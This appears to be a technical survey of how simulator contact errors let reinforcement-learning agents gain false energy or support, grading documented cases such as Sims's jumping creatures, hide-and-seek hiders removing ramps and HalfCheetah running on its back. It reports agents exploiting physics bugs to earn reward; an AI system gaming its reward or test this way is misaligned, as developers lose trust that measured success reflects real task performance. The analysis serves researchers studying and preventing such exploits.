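A robot can load a contact spring slowly and release it fast. If a leg presses a 1 kg foot into the example floor with 300 N, the foot sinks 3 mm and the spring stores 0.45 J. When the leg stops pressing, an undamped floor pushes the foot out at 0.95 m/s within 5 ms, an average power of 90 W. The motor supplied all the energy, but it could do so over any length of time, as with a catapult.

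Pushing the foot into the floor and releasing it produces little upward speed when the contact is damped. With critical damping, the foot leaves the example floor at only about 0.35 m/s. With MuJoCo's default contact, the same push and release makes the foot rise at no more than about 0.11 m/s, and it never leaves the floor.

Pressing one limb into another pushes the two apart with equal and opposite forces, so it can't change the momentum of the robot as a whole. It could still kick a leg outward, and the leg could then push against the ground. The claim that a policy could use either form of pressing is an inference.

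Trained agents have exploited simulators by wedging objects against walls. A motor that keeps pushing can drive a simulated object into a wall that would stop a real one. If the wall is thin and the object gets past the middle, the shortest way out is on the far side, and the engine may push the object through. Dharna and colleagues recount that agents playing hide-and-seek in MuJoCo removed ramps from the play area by pushing them into a corner at just the right angle. The change in the shortest way out is only a likely explanation for this.

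A policy could also use ejection to throw an object. Zhou and colleagues placed RoboTwin's can in its basket at 300 poses, with no robot present, and let each physics engine remove any overlap.

| Engine and setting | Poses that threw the can | Exit speed |
|---|---|---|
| PhysX, RoboTwin settings, 10 g can | 91% | 8.77 m/s |
| PhysX, 100 g can | 90% | 6.86 m/s |
| MuJoCo, default time constant of 20 ms | 5% | 0.56 m/s |
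| MuJoCo, time constant of 8 ms | 42% | 1.99 m/s |

Making the can ten times heavier barely slowed it, so its energy rose from about 0.4 J to 2.4 J. The PhysX overlaps came from a fault in collision detection, so the test measures how much energy an overlap can release but not how easily a policy could create one.

### Support and cushioning

Researchers have seen false support most often in grasping. *IPC-GraspSim* (2021) describes objects that stick to a gripper after it lifts because the shapes overlap, so a failed grasp counts as a success. Zhou and colleagues searched episodes from the benchmark RoboLab for objects that moved at least 10 cm with the fingers after the gripper opened. Their rule flagged 179 of 4,800 episodes, and in 10 of the 20 clips they checked, the object stuck to the gripper or passed through it.

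False support can also raise a success rate. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites D-Grasp, a system that learns to grasp from reference hand poses. Its developers noticed that a deeply penetrating reference can improve the score, because the object gets tangled in the hand and can't fall. *Learning joint reconstruction of hands and manipulated objects* (2019) reports a similar trade-off in a vision model that predicts hand and object shapes. On synthetic images, training the model to avoid overlap cut the maximum penetration depth by 33% but made the grasps less stable in simulation. The trade-off isn't inevitable, since a moderate version of the same training reduced the depth on a second dataset without loss of stability.

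A torque penalty doesn't discourage this kind of grasp and may even favour it, because the finger's motors need no torque when contact forces on opposite sides of a sunken fingertip hold the object. A penalty on power, such as the one in *DeVI*, discourages driving the fingers into the object, but power is torque times speed, so the penalty falls to zero once the fingers stop.

Sinking into the floor does not increase the maximum torque with which a walking robot's foot can resist tipping. All the normal forces on a flat floor point upward, so the foot resists tipping only until the whole load has moved to its edge. For a 50 kg robot whose toe is 10 cm in front of its ankle, the limit is 49 N·m on both soft and hard floors.

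A soft floor can even topple a robot that would stand on a hard one. Suppose the robot holds its ankle rigid and stands on four contact points, two of them a distance $a$ in front of the ankle and two the same distance behind. When it leans by a small angle, the contact springs return it to upright only if

$$4ka^2 > mg\ell$$

where $\ell$ is the height of its centre of mass. With $a$ = 10 cm and $\ell$ = 90 cm, $k$ must exceed about 11,000 N/m at each point. Newton's default stiffness of 2,500 N/m is too low.

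Overlap can help keep a foot stable when it changes the shape of the contact. A rounded foot with a radius of 2 cm touches a hard floor at a single point, but if it sinks 2 mm, it meets the floor over a patch 17 mm across. An engine that adds up pressure over the patch then gives the foot some resistance to tipping. On mesh terrain, a sunken foot might also catch on edges whose normals point sideways. Both effects are inferences.

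Cushioning is the better-documented benefit for legged robots. In MuJoCo's default contact, a foot landing at 1 m/s takes about 20 ms to stop and decelerates at no more than about ten times gravity. If a hard foot landed on concrete at the same speed and stopped in 2 ms, its average deceleration would be about fifty times gravity. A policy trained in this soft contact can make the robot stamp its feet without shaking it much. According to *Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Robust Locomotion using Demonstrations from Trajectory Optimization* (2021), policies can perform well in simulation by making hard impacts that exploit weaknesses of the contact model. The paper doesn't attribute the advantage specifically to cushioning or to rebound.

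### Is there anything to gain from critically damped contact?

MuJoCo's default contact is critically damped, which leaves a policy almost no bounce to exploit. The contact returns only about 2% of the energy even without gravity, so neither tapping nor pressing is worthwhile.

The objection fails for some other contact laws. A penalty spring's damping ratio falls under a heavier body, and at a long time step the damper can throw a light foot upward. Engines that correct overlap by setting a velocity have no damping ratio, although spreading the correction over several steps can help prevent bounce. In *Extending Lagrangian and Hamiltonian Neural Networks with Differentiable Contact Models* (2021), a point mass didn't bounce when the simulator removed its overlap over four steps.

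It also matters when the damper acts. Schwarke, Klemm and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion via Differentiable Simulation*, use a penalty force that contains damping only while the bodies approach each other:

$$f_n = k_p d - k_d\min(v_n, 0)$$

Here $d$ is the penetration depth and $v_n$ the separation speed, which is negative during approach. If $k_d$ gives critical damping, a body that arrives at speed $v$ sinks to a depth of $v/(\omega e)$, where $\omega$ is again the natural frequency. The damper then switches off, and the spring returns all its stored energy. The body leaves at $v/e$, or 37% of its approach speed, compared with 13.5% if the damper also acts during separation. The body therefore keeps more than seven times as much energy, even though both contacts have a nominal damping ratio of 1.

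Critical damping protects mainly against propulsion. Damping doesn't prevent false support, because false support involves no motion, and it makes cushioning more useful, because a landing robot benefits from a floor that absorbs its energy.

### What helps training find these routes

A reward for forward speed doesn't depend on where the energy came from, but a policy has to encounter contact errors often enough to learn from them. *Learning to Locomote* (Reda, Tao and van de Panne, 2020) found that torque limits, control frequency, starting states and reward structure all significantly affect learned movement.

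Torque limits matter because stronger motors produce deeper overlap. On a linear spring, doubling the force doubles the depth and quadruples the stored energy.

Exploits that depend on when a foot lands within a time step work better if the timing is repeatable. A foot falling at 1 m/s moves 2 mm in a 2 ms time step, so starting its fall half a millimetre higher delays the landing by a quarter of a time step. A policy that reads exact joint positions in a deterministic simulator could learn such an adjustment. On a real robot, sensor error and variations in the ground would usually be larger than the adjustment.

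Rare simulator errors turn up sooner when many simulations run in parallel. If 4,096 simulated robots each act 50 times a second, they take a million actions in about five seconds of simulated time. *Physical AI* notes that keeping simulation and training on one graphics processor made it possible to train walking policies in minutes, which leaves little time to watch the robots.

Overlap at the start of an episode can supply energy before the robot acts. In *S4R*, Dou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) packed 50 household objects into a small space with gravity off, leaving an average of 773 overlapping pairs. Over the next second, the fastest object reached 7.8 m/s in MuJoCo, 12.5 m/s in PyBullet and 230.6 m/s in Isaac Gym. When they separated the objects before starting the simulation, the objects stayed almost still in all three engines.

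Less extreme overlaps occur in ordinary benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues found that in 650 of the 2,000 stored starting states in LIBERO, a set of robot manipulation tasks, objects were up to 37.7 mm deep inside the floor or table. MuJoCo pushed them out at up to 1.83 m/s, but the objects came to rest before the policy acted. The policy succeeded in 96.2% of episodes that started this way and 94.8% of the others, so the overlaps hardly affected its score.

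If training begins while overlapping objects are still separating, a policy could learn to steer that motion. *Assembling Two Parts in One Hand* (2026) takes its starting hand pose and object poses from separate sources, so the hand and objects usually overlap. It therefore runs the simulator for a few steps with the hand fixed before each episode begins.

Frequent overlap between objects during training doesn't always lead to a successful exploit. *Midas* (2022) compared two policies for putting a peg in a hole, one trained in Bullet and the other in a simulator that prevents overlap. The Bullet policy often ended with the parts overlapping, even when they hadn't overlapped at the start. After about 20 rounds of training, it succeeded about 75% of the time, compared with over 90% for the other policy.

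Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *IndustReal*, also trained robots to insert pegs. They warn that an agent can exploit inaccurately simulated collisions, but their policy trained without regard to overlap succeeded less than 40% of the time, even when insertions with deep overlap counted as successes. In both tasks, overlap seems to have made learning harder rather than making success easier.

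### What gets in the way

Randomness in the policy's actions removes gains that depend on precise timing. Schwarke and colleagues explain that common reinforcement learning methods randomly vary actions and improve the average result, which smooths out the sudden jumps that contact creates. A noisy policy therefore gains almost nothing on average from tapping when the simulator uses a 2 ms time step, but it still gains with a 5 ms step.

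A low control rate limits how fast a policy can tap the floor. *InterPrior*'s controller acts 30 times a second, so it can command at most 15 down-and-up movements a second. But many policies output target joint angles, and a simulated spring and damper in each joint move it toward its target at every physics step. A leg with stiff, lightly damped joints could therefore vibrate against the floor faster than its policy acts.

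Torque penalties discourage tapping and pressing, which need large forces. They make the energy gained from overlap at a reset relatively more valuable, because the motors don't have to supply it.

### Gaits learned on soft and hard ground

In the most direct comparison, Schwarke and colleagues trained a simulated quadruped with several contact models. With the soft model described above, it learned to hop. With hard contact, it placed its feet unreasonably and sometimes failed, while a smoothed version of hard contact produced a stable gait. These policies learned from exact derivatives of the simulation. PPO, a standard algorithm that doesn't need them, produced a stable gait even with hard contact.

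The hopping is consistent with a floor whose damper switches off during rebound, but the experiment doesn't establish that the robot hopped to recover energy, because changing the contact model also changed the derivatives that guided learning. *DiffSim2Real* (Bagajo, Schwarke and colleagues, 2024) describes the gaits learned on soft contact as stable, so soft contact doesn't always produce hopping. Policies can also learn to move without soft contact. *Dojo* (2022) trained two standard walking models, a half-cheetah and a four-legged ant, with hard contact and a penalty on control effort.

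*Locomotion analysis of a quadruped interacting with the lunar granular surface* (2026) trained a robot on rigid ground and on simulated lunar soil, which is soft and absorbs energy. On rigid ground, the robot took wider strides and relied on a strong impulse to secure each foothold. On soil, fast footfalls could slip sideways, and the robot lost more power because the soil resisted its feet as they sank in and pulled out. Reward settings tuned for rigid ground didn't carry over to soil.

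Springy feet can also improve walking without exploiting the simulator. *Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion with Compliant Feet* (2026) trained one policy for each of eight foot stiffnesses and tested every policy on all eight. Mid-range stiffness gave the most stable gait in simulation and on a physical robot. A bouncy gait alone therefore does not prove that a policy is exploiting simulated contact.

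Some researchers soften MuJoCo's contacts to imitate yielding ground. *Robust Humanoid Walking on Compliant and Uneven Terrain with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) varies the contact time constant of the feet between 0.02 and 0.4 seconds during training. At 0.4 seconds, with solimp at its default, a free body resting on one contact point would sink 7.8 cm into the floor. If the floor kept its default time constant and had equal priority, MuJoCo would average the two time constants, and the depth would fall to 2.2 cm.

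*Simulating Robotic Locomotion in Sand* (2026) goes further with solimp, lowering the impedance to 0.01 at first touch and 0.5 at 8 cm of overlap. With the default solref, a free body would rest about 3 cm deep on one contact point. The paper notes that such settings can reproduce measured walking after tuning but can't predict walking speed beforehand.

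## Which documented cases rest on contact forces?

Some of the best-known stories about simulated agents that cheat physics involve contact forces, but others have different causes, and the published accounts rarely include a measured force. Two collections have spread most of the stories. Lehman and colleagues compiled one by choosing 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions. The accounts are first-hand, because the researchers who supplied them became co-authors. The other is *Specification Gaming Examples*, a list maintained by the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna. It had around 60 cases according to DeepMind (2020), and it describes each in a sentence or two, often with a link to a video.

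A case counts as traced if the people who studied the simulation identified the contact fault that produced the force. It is plausible if a contact fault would explain the behaviour but nobody has shown that one caused it. A case has another cause if the behaviour needs no false contact force, even if people describe it as a physics exploit.

### Sims's creatures

In the early 1990s, Karl Sims evolved creatures made of jointed rigid blocks and selected them for tasks such as swimming, walking or jumping. Their bodies and controllers evolved together, typically in populations of 300 over 50 to 100 generations.

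Some swimmers reached unrealistic speeds by twitching small parts of their bodies. Lehman and colleagues, who include Sims, report that the simulator at first used a simple Euler method, whose errors built up when parts moved fast. The false force probably came from water drag rather than contact. Sims's simulated water resisted each moving surface in proportion to its area and speed. Like a contact damper, this drag can reverse a body part's motion, and even speed it up, if the engine holds the force constant for too long. The outcome depends on $ch/m$, where $c$ is the drag coefficient, $h$ the time step and $m$ the part's mass. For a cube of side $L$, the drag coefficient grows with $L^2$ and the mass with $L^3$, so $ch/m$ is proportional to $h/L$. If it is 0.5 for a 10 cm block, it is 2.5 for a 2 cm block of the same material, whose velocity then reverses and grows by half at every step.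 This explanation is an inference, but it would account for why the creatures twitched small parts in particular.

The jumpers exploited contact through an error in the code for collision detection and response. If two parts of a creature's body touched at their corners in a certain way, the error threw the creature into the air. Sims fixed the error. The cause is therefore known, although Lehman and colleagues don't give the size of the force or the launch speed.

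Equal and opposite forces between body parts can launch a creature only if it is touching the ground. Suppose a creature on the floor consists of two 1 kg blocks, one above the other, connected by a joint, and a false contact adds 10 J by pushing them apart. The floor stops the lower block from moving down, so the upper block gains all 10 J and leaves at 4.5 m/s. The joint then pulls the lower block along, and the centre of mass rises about 25 cm.

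A simulator could launch a creature by applying unequal forces to two parts of its body that collide. This kind of error occurred in some of Sims's runs, where creatures grew paddle-like limbs and moved by hitting themselves with them because the simulator didn't conserve momentum correctly.

*Specification Gaming Examples* describes the corner-contact exploit as clapping body parts together for free energy, which suggests a repeated movement. A single launch could have been enough to score well, since one of Sims's measures of jumping was the greatest height that the lowest part of the body reached. The list cites Sims's 1994 paper as the original source for both clapping and twitching, but the paper describes neither. It warns only in general terms that evolving creatures will inevitably find and exploit any bug that leaks energy, or even rounding errors. The details come from the 2018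 collection that Sims helped to write.

The simulator that Sims described in 1994 is consistent with the later account. It had replaced Euler's method with a more accurate one that adjusts the time step to the estimated error, and it also shortened the step when a new overlap was too deep. Before scoring a creature, Sims ran a short simulation to push apart any overlapping parts, and discarded the creature if any still overlapped. This would have removed many bodies that could draw energy from overlap at the start.

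In *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims points to a video of outtakes that shows unexpected methods of cheating. Some of the cheating required no fault in the physics. For example, creatures selected for ground speed grew tall and gained speed by falling over. Sims stopped this by letting each creature settle before scoring its speed.

Later researchers repeated Sims's experiment in other engines. In their survey *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers for Physically Simulated Creatures*, Taylor and Massey report using MathEngine, whose solver included Baumgarte stabilisation. Their creatures could therefore have encountered different contact errors from those in Sims's simulator.

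### Soft robots that sank into the floor

The cause has also been traced for the soft creatures that Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved, which drifted across the ground on the floor's corrective pushes. To save computing, the simulator estimated how unstable a body would be from its number of cells and used shorter time steps for bodies with more cells. Evolution produced bodies with only a few cells, which the simulator advanced in long steps.

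This rule let evolution control the contact error through body size, because longer steps allow deeper overlap.

The researchers increased the damping in ground contact, raised the minimum body size and changed how the time step was calculated. Lehman and colleagues say the purpose was more realistic motion, but they don't report how much each change contributed. The explanation is convincing because it identifies each step from small bodies to the upward force. Measuring the energy that the floor supplied would make it stronger.

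*Specification Gaming Examples* cites *Unshackling Evolution* (Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues, 2013) as the original source. That paper describes experiments with evolved soft robots but never mentions the exploit. The researchers used VoxCAD, which simulates soft bodies made of small cubes. Some cubes acted as muscles, changing their volume by 20% in a regular cycle, while others were passive. Each experimental condition had 35 runs, with a population of 30 robots evolving for 1,000 generations in each run. A robot's score was the distance its centre of mass moved in ten muscle cycles.

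One gait in the paper resembles the exploit. Robots that Cheney and colleagues call Jitters moved forward by bouncing their rear section up and down. They evolved only in experiments that rewarded distance and also penalised a robot for its number of cubes, its muscle or the connections between its cubes. A penalty on cubes favours small bodies, which the floor exploit needed.

But the resemblance is weak evidence, because a soft body with pulsing muscles can bounce without any false force, and the researchers may have fixed the simulator before these runs. Cheney and colleagues archived every evolved robot with the source code and settings, so someone could rerun the Jitters with a shorter time step and check whether they still move as far.

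### Sliding legs, ceilings and walls

Some cases on Krakovna's list come from videos. A 2019 programming video by Code Bullet showed creatures learning to walk in the physics engine Box2D. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, the creatures pushed one leg into the other and slid along the ground on "phantom forces" instead of walking.

The forces between the legs cancel, so any lasting forward push must come from the ground. Vibration can produce this push through friction. Suppose a foot slips backward while pressing down with 15 N, then slips forward for an equal time while pressing down with 5 N. With a friction coefficient of 0.8, the ground pushes the creature forward with 12 N and then backward with 4 N, which averages 4 N forward. The same process could explain how upward pushes from the floor made Cheney's soft creatures drift sideways.

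Real machines can also slide by vibrating, so this movement does not prove a simulator error. A bristlebot, a toy made from a toothbrush head and a vibrating motor, slides forward on its slanted bristles. In the Box2D case, however, the energy that keeps the legs vibrating is suspicious. The overlap between the legs may supply it, which makes a contact exploit plausible.

The list also includes a 2015 video by Jesús Higueras, who used a genetic algorithm to evolve a creature that would stick to a ceiling. The score was the creature's average height, and the creature exploited a bug in the physics engine to snap out of bounds. This might happen if the creature pushed so far into the ceiling that the shortest way out was upward. A fault in the creature's joints could also explain it, so a contact exploit is plausible but not established.

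Lehman and colleagues describe a similar case from the development of *NERO*, a video game in which robots evolve while people play. Players placed walls so that the robots would learn to walk around them. Instead, the robots evolved a wiggle that took them up the walls. The developers traced this to a little-known bug in the Torque game engine and fixed it. Lehman and colleagues don't specify which part of the engine was at fault, though a false contact force could hold a robot against a wall or push it upward.

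In another case on the list, the fault was in a contact sensor, so the exploit didn't require an error in the simulated forces. An agent called R2D3 had to stack two blocks so that one of them stayed in contact with a sensor on a wall. It learned to press an object against the sensor in a precise way that kept the sensor active after contact ended, and it earned its reward from the false reading.

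### Hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained agents to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo. Each game had one to three hiders, as many seekers, two ramps and three to nine boxes. A game lasted 240 steps, and the first 40% were unscored to give the hiders time to prepare. At each later step, hiders gained a point if the whole team was out of sight and lost one if a seeker saw any of them. Seekers received the opposite score. An agent could therefore gain or lose up to 144 points per game.

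After about 100 million games, seekers had learned to use ramps to climb into the hiders' shelters. Another 10 million games later, hiders had learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them in place, a strategy that requires no error in the physics.

Some hiders got rid of the ramps. In a caption that Packt Hub reproduces, OpenAI says that they "abuse contact physics" to do this. Removing a ramp is a better defence than locking it, because seekers eventually learned to use the locked ramps again.

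The caption matters because it comes from the people who ran the experiment, but Baker and colleagues mention inaccuracies in the physics only in general terms. They tracked how far boxes and ramps moved and how many the agents locked, but reported no contact forces. The explanation described earlier, that hiders squeezed the ramps through the walls, is therefore plausible but unconfirmed. Training gave the agents many chances to find a rare fault, since one run took 31.7 billion simulated frames to reach the stage at which hiders locked the ramps away.

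In the main version of the game, agents lost 10 points if they strayed too far outside an 18-metre square. A simpler version also penalised agents for taking objects out of the arena. That rule would discourage hiders from removing ramps, although Baker and colleagues don't give this as the reason for it. It would not fix any fault in the contact model.

Seekers found a different use for the ramps. They could launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. A ramp normally turns forward speed into height, so a launch alone doesn't show that contact added energy. An agent that reaches the ramp at 3 m/s has enough kinetic energy to rise 46 cm, and these agents could keep pushing themselves while in the air. A contact exploit is plausible, but establishing it would require comparing the height of a launch with the agent's initial energy and the work done by its own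 force.

*Specification Gaming Examples* also lists "box surfing" among the ways agents exploited the physics simulator. Seekers climbed onto a box, grabbed it and rode it to the hiders' shelter. A real person standing on a box can't push it along without pushing against something else, but Baker and colleagues explain that an agent's movement action applied a force to its body whether or not the agent was touching the ground. When the agent held the box, that force moved both, so the exploit could have worked even if the simulator modeled the contact between them perfectly.

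Bowen Baker told Quanta Magazine, in *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, that the team hadn't expected this. The article describes the simulator as preventing impossibilities such as agents walking through walls. Contact forces are meant to do this, but MuJoCo's soft contacts resist overlap and can still allow it.

The list includes another hide-and-seek case, in which hiders took a box and kept running away from the play area when nothing penalised them for leaving. Running away with a box requires no false force, so this case, too, has a different cause.

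### Does HalfCheetah need a contact error to run on its back?

HalfCheetah is a standard reinforcement learning test in which a two-legged model has to run forward as fast as possible. The model moves only in a vertical plane, so it can't fall sideways. Trained policies sometimes flip it over and run on its back. The reward is enough to explain this behavior, even though it looks like a physics exploit.

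*Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2022) uses a version of the task with the reward

$$R = v_x - 0.1\,\lVert a\rVert^2$$

where $v_x$ is the forward speed and $a$ contains the six motor commands. The reward doesn't depend on which way up the body is, and the episode lasts 1,000 steps even if the model falls over. At 5 m/s, a model on its back earns the same reward for speed as a model on its feet. Ordinary friction can push against either. The paper's reward for Hopper, a one-legged jumping model, has separate terms for height and body angle.

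Policies may learn to run on their backs because training proceeds by small improvements. Falling forward earns more reward than standing still. Once the model is on its back, learning to kick from there can increase the reward further, while getting up brings no immediate reward. This explanation is an inference about training, but it does not require a fault in the contact model.

*Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* (2026) studies a well-trained policy that averaged 9,668 points over five episodes, and describes its behaviour as stable running. In a standard episode of 1,000 steps, that is 9.67 points per step. If each of the six commands lies between −1 and 1, the motor penalty can't exceed 0.6 points per step, so the average speed was between 9.7 and 10.3 m/s, about as fast as an Olympic sprinter. Powerful enough motors could produce this speed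 even if the simulator modelled contact accurately, so the speed doesn't prove an exploit either.

*GPU-Accelerated Continuous-Time Successive Convexification for Contact-Implicit Legged Locomotion* (2026) describes a MuJoCo controller that tries many possible movements and discards those in which the torso tips too far or drops too low. The baseline version also earns reward for alternating its feet. A version that followed a precomputed running motion scored 6.64% higher on HalfCheetah's default reward and looked more stable. An orderly gait can therefore score well without a contact exploit, although the experiment didn't compare that gait with running on the back.

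Krakovna's *Specification Gaming Examples* describes another HalfCheetah failure, from 2021, in which the model spun wildly. The list attributes the failure to an overflow error, which occurs when a number becomes too large for the computer to store. An algorithm maximizing forward speed triggered the error. A bad contact could have helped accelerate the model beforehand, but the reported cause is the overflow.

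None of this rules out a contact exploit in HalfCheetah, but the model's posture is poor evidence for or against one. An upright policy could gain speed from soft contact while a policy running on its back gains none.

### Grasping and overlapping reference motions

Researchers have measured false contact forces in grasping more carefully than they have shown that policies learn to use them. In the best-documented case, a can shot out of a basket in RoboTwin, but no policy had learned to make this happen.

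The RoboLab case, in which objects stuck to open grippers, is less certain. Zhou and colleagues used a rule based on how far objects moved to flag suspicious episodes, then watched a sample of the clips. In half of them, an object stuck to the gripper or passed through it, so the rule alone can't establish that a false force held the object. It is also unclear whether training had favoured such grasps.

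Motion imitation can reward overlap for a different reason. The policy earns more reward the more closely it copies a reference motion, often one captured from a person. Errors of a few millimetres in the recorded positions can put a finger inside the object it is holding. The simulated hand can then match the reference perfectly only by overlapping the object too.

How far the finger actually sinks depends on the contact. Suppose the controller pulls the fingertip towards its target like a spring of stiffness $K$, the target lies a distance $D$ inside the object, and the object is held still. At rest, the controller's pull equals the contact force:

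$$K(D-d_p) = k\,d_p, \qquad d_p = \frac{K}{K+k}\,D$$

where $k$ is the contact stiffness and $d_p$ the penetration depth. With $K$ = 500 N/m and a target 5 mm inside the object, a contact of 10,000 N/m lets the finger sink 0.24 mm and gives a grip force of 2.4 N. The overlapping reference mostly acts as an instruction to squeeze. Engineers use the same method on real robots, where they set a fingertip's target slightly inside an object to control the grip. An overlapping reference is therefore not an exploit in itself.

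With a softer contact of 500 N/m, the finger sinks 2.5 mm and squeezes with only 1.25 N. It is 2.5 mm from the reference instead of 4.8 mm, so the policy earns more reward for a weaker grip. A policy that can choose its own targets could aim deeper and close the remaining gap. Holding the finger 5 mm deep takes only 2.5 N against the soft contact, but 50 N against the stiff one, which may be more than the finger's motors can supply.

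The references in D-Grasp in which the hand and object overlap deeply suggest that overlap can raise the success rate as well as the imitation reward. The developers' explanation is that objects get tangled in the hand. This is plausible, but to confirm this they would have to show which contact forces held the object up.

The precautions that *InterPrior* and *DeVI* take against overlap suggest that developers consider it a serious problem, but they don't show that a policy had learned to exploit it.

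### How researchers identified the causes

| Case | Grade | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sims's jumping creatures | Traced | Researchers' account of a fault in the collision code |
| Cheney's drifting soft creatures | Traced | Researchers' account of the cause and the fixes |
| Ejected objects in RoboTwin | Traced, but not learned | Measured speeds and overlaps |
| Hiders removing ramps | Plausible | Caption to a video |
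| Seekers launching off ramps | Plausible | Caption to a video |
| Box2D creatures sliding on crossed legs | Plausible | Video |
| Creature leaving through a ceiling | Plausible | Video |
| *NERO* robots climbing walls | Plausible | Developers' account of an engine bug |
| Objects stuck to grippers in RoboLab | Plausible | Measured object motion and a sample of clips |
| Objects tangled in the hand in D-Grasp | Plausible | Developers' account |
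| Sims's twitching swimmers | Another cause | Researchers' account of integration errors |
| R2D3's wall sensor | Another cause | Reported bug in the sensor |
| Box surfing | Another cause | Design of the agents' actions |
| Hiders running away with a box | Another cause | No penalty for leaving |
| HalfCheetah running on its back | Another cause | Reward that ignores posture |
| HalfCheetah spinning | Another cause | Reported overflow error |

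Contact forces are a traced or plausible cause in ten of the sixteen cases. Four rest on videos or their captions, and another four on accounts by researchers or developers that give no measured forces. The evidence for the RoboLab case is measured object motion and video. Researchers traced the cause by measurement only for the RoboTwin ejections, and the policy gained nothing from the force in that case.

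## Do these behaviours survive in another simulator or on a real robot?

A behaviour that depends on a false contact force should fail where that force is missing. To test this directly, researchers would have to run a contact-exploiting policy on a robot, or in an engine that differs only in its contact model. Published experiments rarely approximate this test, because engines differ in many ways at once and researchers have little reason to risk a robot on a policy that looks wrong in simulation. Most of the evidence therefore comes from comparisons of simulated and measured impacts, and from ordinary policies that did or didn't transfer.

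### Tossed cubes and a landing robot

In *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, Acosta, Yang and Posa compared Drake, MuJoCo and Bullet with 550 recordings of a 10 cm acrylic cube tossed onto a wooden table. They started each simulation from the real cube's position and velocity and ran it at 1,480 steps per second. An optimiser chose the stiffness, damping and friction that gave each engine the smallest average error.

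| Engine | Fitted stiffness | Fitted damping | Fitted friction | Average position error | Average rotation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 10,800 N/m | 0.4 s/m | 0.10 | 13.5 mm | 16.5° |
| Bullet | 1,800 N/m | 27 N·s/m | 0.36 | 14.9 mm | 16.5° |
| MuJoCo | 3,300 s⁻² | 45 s⁻¹ | 0.22 | 25.1 mm | 21.7° |

The cube bounced less in Drake and Bullet than on the real table. This usually made little difference, but occasionally the simulated cube slid to a stop when the real one bounced and settled on another face. Because of those tosses, the rotation errors varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 20°. Shortening the time step didn't improve any engine's predictions.

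In MuJoCo, the cube sank deeper, stayed in contact longer and bounced more than in the other two engines. The fitted values correspond to a natural frequency of 57 radians per second and a damping ratio of 0.39, compared with 1 in MuJoCo's default contact. In a contact that can only push, that damping ratio gives a restitution of about 0.37, three times the 0.125 estimated for the real cube. At an impact speed of 1 m/s, the cube would sink about 11 mm, more than a tenth of its width.

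More damping could reduce the bounce in a single toss, but no setting lowered MuJoCo's average error across all the tosses. Acosta, Yang and Posa attribute this to the way friction and normal contact interact in MuJoCo. The optimised parameters apparently left too much bounce because reducing it would have made the sliding less accurate.

The fitted friction values also suggest that one parameter can compensate for errors in another. A tilt test on the real cube gave a friction coefficient of 0.18, while the fits range from 0.10 to 0.36. *Fundamental Limitations in Performance and Interpretability of Common Planar Rigid-Body Contact Models* (Fazeli, Zapolsky and colleagues, 2017) fitted six contact models to measured impacts and likewise found the resulting parameters hard to interpret physically. A fitted stiffness may therefore reproduce an object's motion without matching the stiffness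 of the real material.

The second test used 22 jumps by Cassie, a two-legged robot. Acosta, Yang and Posa simulated the 50 ms around each landing in Drake and MuJoCo, and replayed the measured motor torques so that no controller could correct the simulation's mistakes. Both engines closely reproduced how the pelvis slowed down. They were less accurate when Cassie landed on the backs of its feet, because the simulated robot twisted too much. A single contact point can't resist twisting the way a real foot's whole contact area does.

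MuJoCo's best fit for Cassie had a damping ratio of about 3.4, far higher than for the cube. Stiffness made almost no difference to the error. With the fitted values, the contact would need about 165 ms to close two thirds of an overlap, so a 50 ms recording ends before the spring has closed much of it. But stiffness helps determine how deep a robot sinks while standing, and the landing test barely constrains that depth. The researchers also had to shift the recorded pelvis height by up to 2 cm to make the feet touch the ground at the right moment, while most of the overlaps that matter in walking are only a few millimetres.

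The fits support part of the case for soft contact. Cassie's landing impacts lasted tens of milliseconds, perhaps because of the rubber pads on its feet, and a simulation with a rigid floor would not have reproduced this. Acosta, Yang and Posa conclude that a wide range of contact settings can reproduce the overall motion, so users may not need to identify them precisely.

That conclusion is reasonable for ordinary motion but less reassuring about exploits. People chose the tosses and jumps without regard to the simulator's errors, whereas a policy in training can repeatedly return to the movement where an error earns the most reward. Every engine did badly on some tosses, often ones where an edge or corner struck the table, and the researchers couldn't find a property that distinguished these tosses from the rest.

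### Later measurements

Later work has added materials and methods but has done less to settle how accurate the engines are. *GAUGE* (2026), a benchmark for simulators and video models, lists coefficients of restitution of 0.37 for wood on wood and about 0.36 for a plastic pyramid on wood. MuJoCo's default contact returns at most 13.5% of the approach speed, so it would make both objects bounce too little. Default settings can therefore remove bounce that real objects have, which is the opposite problem from unwanted bounce.

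*Few-Shot Neural Differentiable Simulator* (2026) fits contact parameters, including friction and parts of MuJoCo's solimp curve, to three recordings of one 3D-printed cube colliding with another, and tests the result on 14 more. The cameras took 60 frames per second, or one every 17 ms, and a default MuJoCo contact takes about 20 ms to reach its greatest depth. The recordings therefore show where the cubes went after the collision but very little of the collision itself.

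Some researchers have reused the acrylic cube data. *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (2025) compares simulators over four steps of 6.8 ms. In its MuJoCo set-up, impedance rises from 0.05 to 0.95 over 10 mm of overlap, which would let a body resting on one contact point sink about 5 mm. The comparison covers only 27 ms, which is too short to establish whether the cube comes to rest at a sensible height. *Neural Robot Dynamics* (2025) tunes a simulator by hand to match the tosses, trains a neural network on simulated tosses, and then corrects the network with real ones.

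When many objects collide, a tiny error in the first impact can change where everything ends up. *GPUSimBench* (2026) therefore repeats a collision between a ball and an array of cubes, and compares the spread of final positions in the simulator with the spread in the laboratory. This is a fairer test than matching one run, but it doesn't show which impact was simulated incorrectly.

Validation is harder still on a robot that is correcting its own movement. After an impact, the controller changes the velocities that the experimenter wants to measure, and the robot's joints and links vibrate. *Impact-Aware Robotic Manipulation* (2024) therefore measures how much the controller has to correct the robot's movement after impact. These corrections should be small if the predicted velocities are right.

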